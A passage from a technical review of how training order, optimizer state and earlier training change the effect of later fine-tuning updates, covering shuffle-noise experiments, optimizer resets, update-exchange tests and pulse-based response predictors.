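Var(Y) ≈ η² × K/(K − 1) × σ_φ² × Σ_r (W_r − W̄)²

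The last sum is zero when all positions have equal weight. Sweeney compared the underlying predictions with 64 orderings in each of four combinations of model and data. The predictions correlated with the results at 0.75 to 0.98, but the actual differences were only 62 to 80 per cent as large as predicted.

To see how shuffle noise affects an ordinary comparison, Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on two mixtures of mathematics and code, one split 50/50 and the other 70/30. Each mixture had 25 runs of 512 AdamW steps, each with a different shuffle seed. The gap in the table is the 50/50 mixture's loss on held-out text minus the 70/30 mixture's. Pairing every run on one mixture with every run on the other gives 625 pairs, and the sign-change rate is the share of these pairs whose gap has the opposite sign to the average gap.

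| Learning rate | Average gap | Standard deviation between shuffles | Sign-change rate | Seeds needed per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.00159 | 0.00111 | 16.5% | 8 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00083 | 0.00168 | 33.0% | 65 |
| 0.0002 | −0.00127 | 0.00422 | 43.7% | 174 |

If the average gap correctly shows which mixture is better, a developer who trained each mixture once at the middle learning rate would have picked the wrong one a third of the time. The pairs reuse the same 50 runs, so the rates describe this experiment and are less precise than rates from 625 independent trials would be.

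The last column follows from the same seed-count formula that Kirouane and Petrocheilos used, except that Sweeney aims to detect a true gap Δ eight times out of ten instead of nine:

n ≥ 15.7 (σ/Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between shuffles. For the middle rate this is 15.7 × (0.00168/0.00083)², or about 65 seeds per side. Sweeney's 25 were enough only at the lowest rate. At the highest, the standard error of the average gap is about 0.0012, nearly as large as the gap itself, so the apparent change of winner may be chance. For an interaction of the same size as the middle gap, each of the three trained models would need about 97 seeds.

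The standard deviation grew by a factor of 3.8 when the learning rate quadrupled, roughly as expected for a first-order effect. But results from three learning rates aren't enough to distinguish the effect of the optimizer's memory from other effects of order over 512 steps.

Using the same shuffle for every run makes a comparison repeatable but doesn't show how much a different shuffle would change it. Runs can share a shuffle by accident, as in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text. Its three seeds changed the initial weights, but a setting in the training code kept the data order the same, so the study describes its reported spread as a lower bound.

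### Longer runs

The position weights matter less as a run gets longer. With β = 0.9, every gradient more than about 44 steps from the end has a weight above 0.99. If a 16-step run uses A for the first half and B for the second, swapping the halves shifts the endpoint by 2.9η times the gradient difference. As the halves get longer, the 2.9 rises toward a limit of β/(1 − β) = 9. For two stages of several hundred steps each, momentum's first-order effect is equivalent to only about nine steps of training.

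Longer windows also give curvature more time to act. In Sweeney's calculations, the largest coefficient of the second-order terms was 0.39 times the first-order coefficient at 16 steps, 1.69 times at 32 and 168 times at 256. The actual effects also depend on the learning rate, the gradients and the curvature, so no single window length is safe for every model. Sweeney checked the predicted curvature correction in 192 local tests. Its correlation with the measured remainder was 0.80 in the 65 tests where the correction was smaller than the memory effect, and about zero in the 73 where it was at least five times as large as the memory effect.

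According to Sweeney, if a run is made of many short windows and each has its own random shuffle, the order effects partly average out and their total grows only with the square root of the number of windows. If every window repeats the same order, the total can grow in proportion to the number of windows. Both of Sweeney's results assume that later training doesn't amplify earlier differences.

Whether the effects accumulate also depends on how much of the past gradients the optimizer has stored but not yet applied. In the two-step example, suppose both runs continue on the same data with constant gradients. After 20 more steps, the difference between them shrinks from 0.09η(g_B − g_A) to 0.011η(g_B − g_A), because the later gradient's total weight approaches that of the earlier one. A lasting first-order effect must have another cause, such as AdamW's changing denominator.

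Taking the optimizer's memory into account has so far helped only a little in choosing an order. With AdamW, an exploratory score that included the optimizer's state picked the better order in 59.6 per cent of Sweeney's trials at ten steps per source. Guo had more success in a language model with 0.3 million parameters. Schedules chosen by tracking each change through a whole eight-step window gave a lower loss than schedules chosen by its immediate effect in 10 of 12 training runs, though by only 0.0005 on average. Guo's calculation also requires knowing the next eight batches.

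### Resetting the optimizer between stages

A reset sets both averages and the step count back to zero but keeps the model's weights. It discards any part of A's gradients that the optimizer has not yet applied. In the two-step momentum example, A and B then each have a weight of 0.10 in either order, and the first-order effect disappears. With η = 0.1 in the one-weight example, the order effect changes from 0.0266 to −0.0004, and the remaining −0.0004 is due entirely to curvature.

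A fine-tuning stage makes the same change to the model's weights wherever it comes in the sequence, provided that every stage starts with fresh optimizer averages and the same learning-rate schedule, and that the weights move so little that each batch's gradient stays constant. This holds even for AdamW, whose updates aren't linear within a stage. The optimizer still weights batches within a stage unequally, so the result still varies with how they are shuffled.

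A reset also leaves A's effect on the weights in place, so the order effects from curvature described in the survey *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) remain. The reset also changes B's training, because AdamW's first step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about η. Developers therefore often raise the learning rate gradually after a reset. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) does both each time it adds layers to a model, partly to keep the old averages from biasing the deeper network.

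Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD*, measured how resetting the optimizer's stored average affects image classifiers trained with momentum. They trained two copies of a classifier for a few steps on the same images, altered differently for each copy, for instance with changed colours for one and blur for the other. They then gave both copies the same second update and measured whether their predictions moved further apart. When they kept the stored average, the distance grew significantly in 35 of 50 set-ups and shrank in 12. When they reset it before the second update, the distance grew in 22 and shrank in 25, and the mean change switched sign in 14. The gap between the two training orders also grew more slowly with the number of steps after a reset, but it did not disappear.

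Keeping or resetting the optimizer's old averages may hardly matter over a long second stage of training. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), a model with 405 million parameters reached a similar loss after 40 billion tokens of further training either way. The decay rates were 0.9 and 0.95, so the old averages made up less than 0.01 per cent of the current ones after 200 steps. Fine-tuning often uses 0.999 for the second average, which leaves 37 per cent of the old value after 1,000 steps. Resetting this slower average can matter more than resetting the first. In *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023), resetting only the second average helped a reinforcement learning agent considerably, while resetting only the first did little.

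Some results clearly depend on the weights. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) combined the weights of two training runs into hybrid networks and trained them further with fresh optimizer averages or those of either parent. The main findings were the same in all three cases. A first stage's optimizer could also influence later training through the weights it produced. In language models with 1.2 billion parameters, *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) found only small interactions between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers in their effects on benchmark scores.

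## The same update applied to different model states

Earlier training changes the weights, so the same weight change may have a different effect than it would have had at the base checkpoint, even after an optimizer reset. One way to test this is to record the weight change from a training step in one model and add it to the weights of another.

In *Training, learning and inference*, Mian Wang (2026) ran such tests on thirteen training runs of nanoGPT, a small open-source implementation of the GPT architecture. The models learned to predict the next token in cyclic sequences rather than ordinary text. Wang later extended the tests to other kinds of network in *Unified dynamics of training, learning, inference, and reinforcement in neural networks* (2026).

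### Exchanging updates between runs

Wang paired similar checkpoints from different runs. From each checkpoint, one copy took the next training step and another skipped it. Wang then added each run's weight change to the other run's checkpoint. The observable was the margin m, the logit of the right answer minus that of its strongest rival. At weights θ, the response to a weight change Δ is

R(θ, Δ) = m(θ + Δ) − m(θ)

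The same weight change Δ produced a different response R at each checkpoint, so its effect depends on the model it is applied to. Because Δ was the same in both cases, the difference can't come from the data producing a different weight change in each model. In separate tests, Wang kept the weights and gradient fixed and swapped only the optimizer's stored quantities to see how they alter the weight change.

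The exchange is weaker evidence about successive updates than it may seem, because two runs that start from different random weights can end up using different hidden units for the same function. A weight change that strengthens a useful unit in one network may then affect an unrelated unit in the other. A test of additivity would apply the same update to the base checkpoint and to that checkpoint after one earlier update. Most units still serve the same function in both, so their responses to the update could differ much less.

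Wang also found that checkpoints with the same loss, accuracy or number of steps went on to gain and lose abilities differently, so these usual measures of progress don't identify a model's state. Wang then tested which of seven groups of measurements explained a model's response to an update. Three helped consistently: the answer's margin before the update, how the update acts on that answer, and the current weights and optimizer averages. Given these three, the run's earlier history didn't reliably explain anything more. This is expected, because earlier training can influence a later step only through the weights and the optimizer's stored quantities.

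### One update at partial strength

Wang also added a recorded update back to the weights it came from, at 0, 12.5, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of its strength. Some response curves were nearly linear, and the others took four recurring shapes. A saturating response grows more slowly as the strength increases, and an accelerating one grows faster. A response that turns back is larger at partial strength than at full strength. When the response changes sign, the update helps at low strength and harms at full strength, or the reverse.

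A model with two weights can produce all of these curves. Following one of Wang's examples, let the weights be a and b and the output be ab. Suppose a is 0 and the full update adds 1 to a and subtracts 1 from b. Applying a fraction α of the update changes the output by αb − α². The table shows the effect of this update on five models that all start with an output of 0.

| Starting b | Shape | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
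|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Near-linear | 2.48 | 4.94 | 9.75 | 14.44 | 19.00 |
| 2 | Saturating | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| −1 | Accelerating | −0.14 | −0.31 | −0.75 | −1.31 | −2.00 |
| 1.5 | Turning back | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | Changing sign | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.04 | −0.20 |

The five models have the same output before the update, but the update raises it by 19 in one model and lowers it by 2 in another. In the last row, an experimenter who tested only half of the update would expect the full update to help.

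A quadratic formula describes these curves exactly. In nanoGPT, where each complete update was a single training step, neither a linear nor a quadratic approximation calculated at the starting weights reliably predicted the update's effect, so higher-order terms must have mattered. This is consistent with the finding that losses are nearly linear over short distances along one gradient direction, because a full step during training from scratch can be much longer.

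Wang doesn't report how often each shape occurred, in nanoGPT or elsewhere. The follow-up gives only the combined share of responses that were nonlinear by Wang's criterion, for some of the other networks. Nonlinear responses were a minority in three of them: 32.23 per cent in ResNet-18 (an image classifier), 35.71 per cent in a mixture of experts (an image classifier that routes each input to a few specialized parts), and 19.25 per cent in a diffusion model (which generates images by removing noise). In a network that processes graphs, one of three training runs had only 1.56 per cent, below the threshold Wang had set in advance.

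### Predicting whether an answer flips

Wang used the quadratic approximation to predict whether each answer would be right after a training step. Let g_c be the right answer's logit minus that of a rival answer c. For a weight change Δ, the predicted value after the step is

ĝ_c = g_c + Dg_c[Δ] + ½ D²g_c[Δ, Δ]

where Dg_c[Δ] is the slope of g_c along the weight change and D²g_c[Δ, Δ] is its curvature in the same direction. If ĝ_c is positive for every rival, the formula classifies the answer as right after the step. Comparing this with the known answer before the step shows whether it should flip.

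On Wang's held-out runs, the method was right in 4,652 of 5,088 cases (91.43 per cent). The table compares its accuracy for each of the four possible outcomes with that of the obvious baseline, a rule that predicts no change. The baseline's figures follow from its definition.

| Outcome | Quadratic formula | No-change rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed right | 87.18% | 100% |
| Right to wrong | 98.91% | 0% |
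| Stayed wrong | 95.90% | 100% |
| Wrong to right | 83.95% | 0% |
| Average of the four | 91.49% | 50% |

The no-change rule's overall accuracy is the share of answers that didn't flip, which Wang doesn't report. Wang does give a balanced accuracy of 92.17 per cent, which presumably averages the success rates for answers that were right and wrong after the step. Together with the rates in the table, this implies that at most about 82 per cent of the answers stayed the same, so the formula beat the no-change rule by at least 9 points. But 92.17 per cent is also the ordinary accuracy that Wang reports for all twelve runs in the prediction study. If the match is a copying error and not a coincidence, the 82 per cent limit doesn't hold.

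The number of cases also overstates the amount of independent evidence. The full set of 15,264 cases came from 72 training steps, an average of 212 answers per step. At that rate, the 5,088 held-out cases represent about 24 steps.

The formula can classify answers well while predicting the size of an effect poorly, because classification depends only on whether the final margin is above or below zero. Suppose an update lowers a margin from 3 to 2.5 and the formula predicts a final margin of 1.5. The predicted drop is three times too large, but the answer is still correctly classified as right. Wang's two findings are therefore compatible, since local extrapolation often mispredicted the margin after a full update but usually got its sign right.

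The formula made far more mistakes about answers that were right after the step than about answers that were wrong. One likely reason is that an answer counts as right only if it beats every rival. The formula therefore mispredicts a right answer if its error for any one rival is large enough, but it mispredicts a wrong answer only if it puts that answer ahead of all its rivals.

In practice, the formula can't replace training because it needs the actual weight change, which is available only after the program has computed the step. By then, applying the step and checking the answers takes less compute than using the formula. To predict the effect of B after A with the formula, a developer would first have to train on A and then compute B's step from the resulting model.

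All of the replications so far come from Wang. The first paper includes tests on ResNet-18 and the diffusion model, with three training runs each, and the follow-up adds the mixture of experts, the graph network and a spiking network. In all 96 exchanges of updates between states in the first three of these networks, the difference in response exceeded the threshold set in advance. The flip predictor's average accuracy across the four outcomes was between 96.95 and 98.62 per cent in every new network except the spiking one. In that network it was only 70.74 per cent, despite an overall accuracy of 95.31 per cent, because the units switch on and off abruptly and derivatives are a poor guide to such changes.

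Both papers are single-author preprints on small models, and neither tests fine-tuning on a pretrained language model. According to the follow-up, AI systems including OpenAI Codex and ChatGPT designed and ran the experiments under Wang's direction. The code and most of the records are public, so others can check the results.

### More damage after longer pretraining

The effect of a fine-tuning update on a language model can depend on how long the model was pretrained. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints did better on every benchmark. But after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations used to teach models to follow instructions, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens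 did worse than the one at 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3 per cent lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2 per cent lower on the ARC science questions. Its results were about the same as those of the checkpoint at 1.5 trillion tokens.

This comparison has the form of the four-model test. Update A is the extra 0.7 trillion tokens of pretraining, and update B is the fine-tuning stage. On ARC, A raised the score without B but lowered it by about 2 per cent with B. The interaction is therefore negative and larger in magnitude than the 2 per cent drop. Because A's effect changes sign, no order-preserving rescaling of the score can remove the interaction.

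The test isn't perfectly controlled. Springer and colleagues tuned the fine-tuning learning rate separately for each checkpoint, so B was not exactly the same update each time. The checkpoints also came from one pretraining run whose learning rate fell over time, which could affect how they respond to fine-tuning.

To remove the second problem, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text from the C4 dataset. They lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. They then added random noise to the trained weights, scaling the noise to the spread of the initial random weights. They measured damage by the increase in *perplexity* (the exponential of the average loss per token) on C4. For noise of a fixed size, the increase grew steadily with the amount of pretraining.

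This trend can't be an artifact of measuring damage in perplexity rather than loss. A given increase in loss raises perplexity by less when perplexity starts lower, so the damage measured in loss must have grown even faster.

At first, the benefit of more pretraining outweighed the greater damage from the noise, so models trained for longer still had lower perplexity after the noise was added. Past a certain point, more pretraining led to higher perplexity after the noise. With larger noise, this point came after fewer tokens.

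Springer and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned the small models on mathematics problems, Python code and questions about social situations. At a fixed learning rate, longer pretraining led to a larger increase in C4 perplexity. Higher learning rates also led to larger increases. Fixing the learning rate makes the amount of weight change only roughly comparable across models, so the noise experiment is better evidence that models pretrained for longer are more sensitive to weight changes.

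A lower learning rate can sometimes avoid the damage, but the model then learns less of the new task. When Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for the new task at each checkpoint, C4 perplexity still eventually got worse with longer pretraining in four of the six reported tests with 30-million-parameter models. Performance on the new task also got worse in two of the six.

They explain the pattern with a two-layer linear network, whose simplest version is again a product ab. Suppose pretraining has to learn a feature of strength s, so that ab should equal s and the loss is (ab − s)². Before learning the feature, both weights are 0. Afterwards, both are √s. Now add independent noise with standard deviation γ to each weight. Learning the feature has removed s² from the expected loss, but it has also added 2γ²s, because the noise in each weight is now multiplied by the other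 weight. The net change is

s(2γ² − s)

With γ = 0.3, learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by 1 but adds 0.18 under noise. A feature of strength 0.1 lowers the loss by only 0.01 and adds 0.018, so learning it raises the noisy model's loss overall. The network in the theory learns its strongest features first, so longer pretraining adds weaker and weaker features until each new one increases the noisy model's loss.

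The effect may depend on how much pretraining a model has had for its size. OLMo-1B received about 3,000 tokens per parameter, and the 30-million-parameter models received up to about 4,300. Springer and colleagues found no decline in OLMo-7B up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter, and don't know whether one would appear with more pretraining. The effects of large differences in pretraining are also weak evidence of how much a short fine-tuning stage changes a model's sensitivity to the next one.

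### Perturbations early and late in training

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that their networks were most sensitive to small weight changes at the start of training, which at first seems to be the opposite result. They trained pairs of twin networks to the end, changing one copy's weights slightly at a chosen point with either random noise or a rescaled gradient step on one extra batch.

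The two final networks were compared by their *loss barrier*, the largest rise in training loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights, relative to the losses at its ends. A barrier near zero suggests that both runs ended in the same low-loss region, or basin.

Kwok and colleagues perturbed ResNet-20, a small image classifier, at different points in training. At the start, a gradient-step perturbation of 0.01 per cent of the size of the initial weights produced a large barrier, as did changing a single weight. The same perturbations had much less effect after only 0.5 per cent of training. After half of training, only very large perturbations, about 10 per cent of the size of the initial weights, produced any barrier. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) also reports that an early perturbation of about 10⁻⁷ led to large barriers at the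 end of training.

Two networks could have a barrier between them just because they hold the same units in a different order. Kwok and colleagues reordered the units to match, but this didn't lower the barriers. Using a wider, shallower network and raising the learning rate more slowly at the start made early training more stable, but even together these changes didn't remove the barriers.

These results also show that a perturbation's effect is not proportional to its size. In Kwok and colleagues' plots of the distance between the two runs over time, the curves for different perturbation sizes were nearly indistinguishable.

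Springer and colleagues' noise test measures the damage to a model immediately, whereas Kwok and colleagues measure how far apart two runs end after both have continued to train. A single weight θ with the loss (θ² − 1)²/4 shows how the two measurements can differ. The loss has minima at 1 and −1 and a peak between them at 0.

If θ is 0.01 early in training, subtracting 0.02 moves it to −0.01, where the loss is exactly the same. Further training then takes the original run to 1 and the perturbed run to −1, a final separation of 2. If θ has already reached 1 late in training, subtracting 0.02 raises the loss by about 0.0004, but further training brings θ back to 1 and the final separation is zero.

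That repair requires more training on the original task. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned their model on different data, so training did little to push its weights back toward their old values, and they evaluated it on C4 without further pretraining. Damage to the original abilities could therefore remain.

The two studies also use different measures of time. Kwok and colleagues' main result compares early and late perturbations within one run. When they compared fine-tuning runs that began after different amounts of pretraining, the results were mixed. Longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable for image classifiers. Among BERT checkpoints taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps, the last had the largest barriers on two of five language tasks. Longer pretraining could also make OLMo less stable when fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Kwok and colleagues suggest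 that their BERT result may be related to Springer and colleagues' result. Within each fine-tuning run, earlier perturbations still had larger effects than later ones.

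## Short test updates as a measure of how a checkpoint will respond

The same update can help one checkpoint and harm another, so a response measured at the base checkpoint may no longer hold after further training. Researchers can measure responses again at each new checkpoint by briefly training copies of it on a few standard tasks and recording what changes. They can then use the results to predict the effect of the training they plan to do.

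### What benchmark scores leave out

A checkpoint's current scores are not enough, in general, to predict how it will respond to an update, although using them would take less compute than running a test update. *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) shows why. If two checkpoints have identical scores, any method that uses only the scores must make the same forecast for both. Suppose an update would raise a score by 3 points at one checkpoint and lower it by 1 point at the other. The best single forecast is +1, which is wrong by 2 points in both cases. Whatever the forecast, at least one of the errors will be at least half the difference between the two responses.

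*No Second Run* (SII and Xinxu AI, 2026) fine-tuned each of 23 pretraining checkpoints of a 30-billion-parameter model on the same data and compared scores before and after. Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens of pretraining, the average score before fine-tuning stayed near 61, while the average after fine-tuning rose from 65.3 to 66.8. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.80 among the 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.44 among the 10 later ones. However, the two averages come from different benchmarks, which may explain some of the disagreement and means that subtracting one from the other does not give the effect of fine-tuning. The study also fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, so small differences between neighbouring checkpoints may be noise.

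### Four pulses from one checkpoint

Liu and colleagues describe each checkpoint by 25 numbers, which they call its L-State. Five of these measure its current capabilities, using the average log-probabilities it gives to the reference answers in mathematics (GSM8K), programming (MBPP), science (SciQ) and reading comprehension (BoolQ), and to ordinary text (WikiText-2).

The other 20 numbers are the changes in each of the five capabilities after each of four pulses. For each pulse, Liu and colleagues train a separate copy of the checkpoint for eight AdamW steps on 32 examples of one synthetic task, such as applying two rules in a row or adding up entries in a table. The training changes only a small LoRA adapter and starts with empty optimizer averages. Liu and colleagues measure the impulse response only at the end of the pulse, not how it develops during later training.

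The pulse measurements are then used to predict how eight fine-tuning steps on 32 examples from GSM8K, MBPP, SciQ or BoolQ would affect the same five capabilities. The pulses use no data from these four datasets, so a developer could reuse the same measurements for many candidate datasets.

### The linear formula and its error

The more structured of their two prediction methods rests on the formula

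r = B(x)a + d

where x is the checkpoint's state, r lists the five changes in capability per unit of training strength, and d is the error. The matrix B(x) has one column for each pulse, and each column is the measured response to that pulse, apart from a common scale. The list a contains four weights that describe the target update. The prediction is therefore a weighted sum of the four pulse responses.

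The table gives an invented example for mathematics training and two of the five capabilities.

| | Schema mapping | Rule chaining | Symbolic rewriting | Table aggregation | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the sum | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.3 | – |
| Response in mathematics | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Response in programming | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

At another checkpoint, the rule-chaining pulse might have no effect on mathematics. The same weights would then predict a gain of 0.03 instead of 0.15. The weights stay the same at every checkpoint, so the formula accounts for state dependence only through the pulse responses. Liu and colleagues estimate the weights from other model families, for which they have measured both the pulses and the target updates. They use ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients.

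The error d has two sources, and Liu and colleagues prove that its length is at most

‖J‖ε + ½LhV²‖a‖²

The matrix J contains the slopes of the five capabilities with respect to the model's weights. The number ε is the maximum distance between the target update's average weight change and a weighted sum of the pulses' average weight changes. Shorter training doesn't necessarily reduce this part of the error, because the target data may push the model in a direction the pulses don't cover.

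The other part comes from curvature. L limits how quickly the slopes in J change as the weights move, h is the strength of the training, and V limits the size of the weight changes. Because r is a response per unit of strength, the curvature error in the actual change in capability can grow as h². This is the same kind of error as the self-curvature of a single gradient step, but over an episode of eight steps.

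Their other method, which they call the direct readout, is an unconstrained ridge regression. For each target update, it predicts each of the five capability changes from all 20 pulse measurements, which requires 100 coefficients instead of the linear formula's four. For example, it can use a pulse's effect on reading to predict the target's effect on programming. The linear formula predicts each capability only from the pulses' effects on that capability. Accurate regression predictions would show that the pulses are informative, but not that the target's effect is a sum of pulse responses.

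### Predictions for unseen model families

Liu and colleagues tested both methods on 135 checkpoints from five families of instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each family, they trained a LoRA adapter three times with different seeds. They saved it at the start and after each of eight short episodes on other synthetic tasks. The resulting 27 checkpoints in each family share the same underlying weights, so they are probably much more alike than checkpoints from different families.

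They developed the methods on Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2, predicting each family's responses from those of the other two. For GLM-4-9B, and later for Granite-3.1-8B, they recorded all the predictions before running any of the target updates, so they could not adjust the predictions to fit the results. The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE), measured in standard deviations of the responses in the families used for fitting.

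| Predictor | Three development families | GLM | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current capabilities only | 9.987 | 1.339 | 1.172 |
| Average response in the other families | 7.895 | – | – |
| Average response at the matching checkpoints | 7.913 | 0.939 | 0.692 |
| Unconstrained regression on the pulses | 7.772 | 0.712 | 0.544 |
| Linear formula | 7.777 | 0.624 | 0.634 |

In development, both pulse methods reduced mean squared error by 39.4 per cent compared with the predictor based on current capabilities. On GLM, the regression reduced it by 71.8 per cent and the linear formula by 78.3 per cent. On Granite, the regression did best, with a reduction of 78.4 per cent.

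However, the capability-only predictor is a weak baseline. In development, it did worse than predicting the average response in the other families. Compared with that average, the pulse methods reduced squared error by only about 3 per cent.

Improvement was greater on GLM and Granite. The strongest baseline there was the average response at the matching checkpoints, those with the same seed and position in the other families' training runs. This baseline requires no pulses. The better pulse method's squared error was 56 per cent lower than the baseline's on GLM and 38 per cent lower on Granite.

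In the development result, about three quarters of the capability-only predictor's total squared error came from one family, Mistral. Liu and colleagues break down the results by family for a third predictor, a regression on all 25 numbers. Its squared error was 90 per cent lower than the capability-only predictor's on Qwen, 79 per cent lower on OLMo and 16 per cent lower on Mistral.

To check whether the pulse responses distinguished between checkpoints within a family, Liu and colleagues shuffled them among the checkpoints of each family used for fitting, then refitted this predictor. For Qwen and Mistral, the correct responses gave larger reductions than at least 95 per cent of the shuffled versions. Even with shuffled responses, however, the 95th percentile for Qwen was an 87 per cent reduction. For OLMo, about 60 per cent of the shuffled versions did at least as well as the correct one.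 Much of the improvement may therefore come from measuring how responsive a whole model family is, rather than differences between its checkpoints.

The pulses were also better at predicting the size of a response than its direction. On Granite, the capability-only predictor's forecasts had a median cosine of 0.74 with the five measured changes, compared with 0.32 for the regression on pulses and 0.17 for the linear formula. For responses large enough to have a clear sign, the linear formula predicted the sign with a balanced accuracy of 0.657, against 0.654 for the capability-only predictor. On GLM the linear formula did much better, at 0.754 against 0.366, but only 15 of the 184 clear responses were negative.

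A method can get a low RMSE just by forecasting small effects when the true effects are small. Liu and colleagues' comparisons don't include a predictor that always forecasts no change, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from forecasting small effects.

They also tested how well the predictors chose among the four target updates for a given goal, such as the largest gain in reading. On GLM, choices based on all 25 numbers fell short of the best update by an average of 43 per cent of the gap between the best and worst, compared with 59 per cent for choices based on current capabilities. Choices based on the average from matching checkpoints, which uses no pulses, fell short by 41 per cent. That average also did slightly better in development and on Granite.

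### Weights that don't transfer

For one target update, in which Liu and colleagues trained GLM on science questions, the linear formula predicted the wrong sign for all 28 responses that had a clear sign. The unconstrained regression, which used the same pulse measurements, predicted all 28 signs correctly.

Noise in the target training doesn't explain the reversal. Liu and colleagues repeated the science update four more times at each of the 27 GLM checkpoints, and the effect on science had the same sign in all five runs at every checkpoint. The weights from the development families are a likelier cause. Sets of weights estimated from different combinations of families disagreed, with cosines between −0.56 and 0.32, and the regression penalty shrank the final weights almost to zero. Even so, the formula's RMSE on the science update was 0.82, lower than the 0.97 of the capability-only predictor,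 which had every clear sign right. A forecast close to zero can therefore have a lower RMSE than one that has the correct sign but is too large.

After the GLM test, Liu and colleagues chose the method that had done better in development for each target update. They kept the linear formula for mathematics and reading and used the regression for programming and science. They fixed this choice before the Granite test, where the combination had an RMSE of 0.554, slightly worse than using the regression for every target.

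Once the results from all five families were available, they tested whether the families could share one set of weights. The test rejected exact sharing for programming, science and reading, and was inconclusive for mathematics. For science, the average cosine similarity between the weights of different families was 0.06, and the lowest for any pair was −0.77. Using separate weights for each family reduced the squared error on held-out training runs by 48 per cent for science and 17 per cent overall.

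Even with separate weights for each family and target update, 83 per cent of the squared error remained. This error may come from curvature, noise, differences between checkpoints within a family, or target updates that no sum of these four pulses can reproduce. To get such weights for a new family, a developer would also first have to run the target updates that the method is meant to predict.

### Combining pulses is not running them in sequence

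Liu and colleagues ran each pulse and each target update on a separate copy of the checkpoint. They never ran two pulses in succession and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The linear formula is based on the assumption that responses at a single state combine across different directions of training. It doesn't cover whether the first pulse would change the response to the second.

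The closest thing to a test of additivity used mixtures of pulses. The median relative error of the predicted response to a mixture was 0.34. If the error is relative to the measured response, a typical prediction was off by about a third. Noise in the pulses is unlikely to explain this, because repeated pulses agreed closely (median reliability 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Changing the dose caused larger errors. The median relative error was 0.75 when training changed from eight steps to four or 16, and 0.76 when the number of steps stayed fixed and the strength of the update changed. Linear response requires both adding and scaling to work, but at this scale, adding responses across tasks worked better than scaling one response up or down.

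A further study measured both pulses and target updates at each length on nine of the GLM checkpoints, so it did not need to scale the responses. The RMSE, in the original units of log-probability, was as follows.

| Training steps | Current capabilities | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.443 | 0.101 |
| 8 | 0.453 | 0.188 |
| 16 | 0.486 | 0.288 |

The linear formula did better at all three lengths, but its lead narrowed as training got longer. If strength grew in proportion to the number of steps and curvature caused most of the error, each doubling of the steps would roughly quadruple the error. The error grew by factors of only 1.9 and 1.5, so other sources of error may matter more over these short runs. The best weights for GLM hardly changed with duration. The weights for 8 steps had cosines of at least 0.95 with those for 4 and 16 steps. Even the 16-step runs were much shorter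 than an ordinary fine-tuning stage.

Liu and colleagues don't report a four-model test, but the saved checkpoints contain the measurements for one. The researchers measured the capabilities of the checkpoints just before and just after each of the eight training episodes, and the response of both to the same pulse. The response after the episode minus the response before it is the interaction between the episode and the pulse. The five families provide 480 such pairs of episode and pulse. Comparing them would show how much an earlier update changes the effect of a later one, though only for very short updates.

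### The cost of pulses and probes on the target data

Four pulses take 32 training steps, the same number as running all four target updates. With four candidate datasets of this size, a developer could instead train on each one and measure the results directly. Pulses save training steps only when there are more than four candidates or when training on each candidate would take more steps.

A developer could also start each target update and stop early. In the development families, a predictor that used the first two steps of the target update had an RMSE of 8.07, compared with 7.77 for the regression on pulses. Running two steps for each of four candidates takes eight training steps instead of 32.

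Luo, Long and colleagues (2026), in *TuneAhead*, used a longer probe of this kind, training for 100 steps on the dataset under consideration. They combined measurements from the probe, such as the stability of the loss, with descriptions of the dataset, such as its share of near-duplicates. They used more than 1,300 LoRA fine-tuning runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to train a model that predicts the final score on the MMLU knowledge benchmark. On held-out runs, the RMSE was 3.50 percentage points with only the dataset descriptions, 3.38 with only the probe, and 1.47 with both.

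Those runs all started from the same model, so they show how different updates affect one state. The researchers had to train new predictors to apply the method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-0.5B. The Llama predictor was trained on 400 runs and had an error of 5.02 points, and the Qwen2 predictor was trained on 450 runs and had an error of 3.75 points. They don't claim that a predictor trained on one model will work unchanged on another.

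Extending the probe from 100 to 200 steps gave almost no improvement. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (Luo, Wang and Tang, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect diminishing returns. It divides the expected squared error into a part that would remain even after watching the whole training run and a part that a longer probe can reduce. Under certain assumptions about how training settles down, the reducible part can't shrink faster than Kc^(−α), where c is the length of the probe and K and α depend on the task. If α is 0.5, for example, halving this part requires a probe at least about four times as long.

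### Whether a response is repeatable

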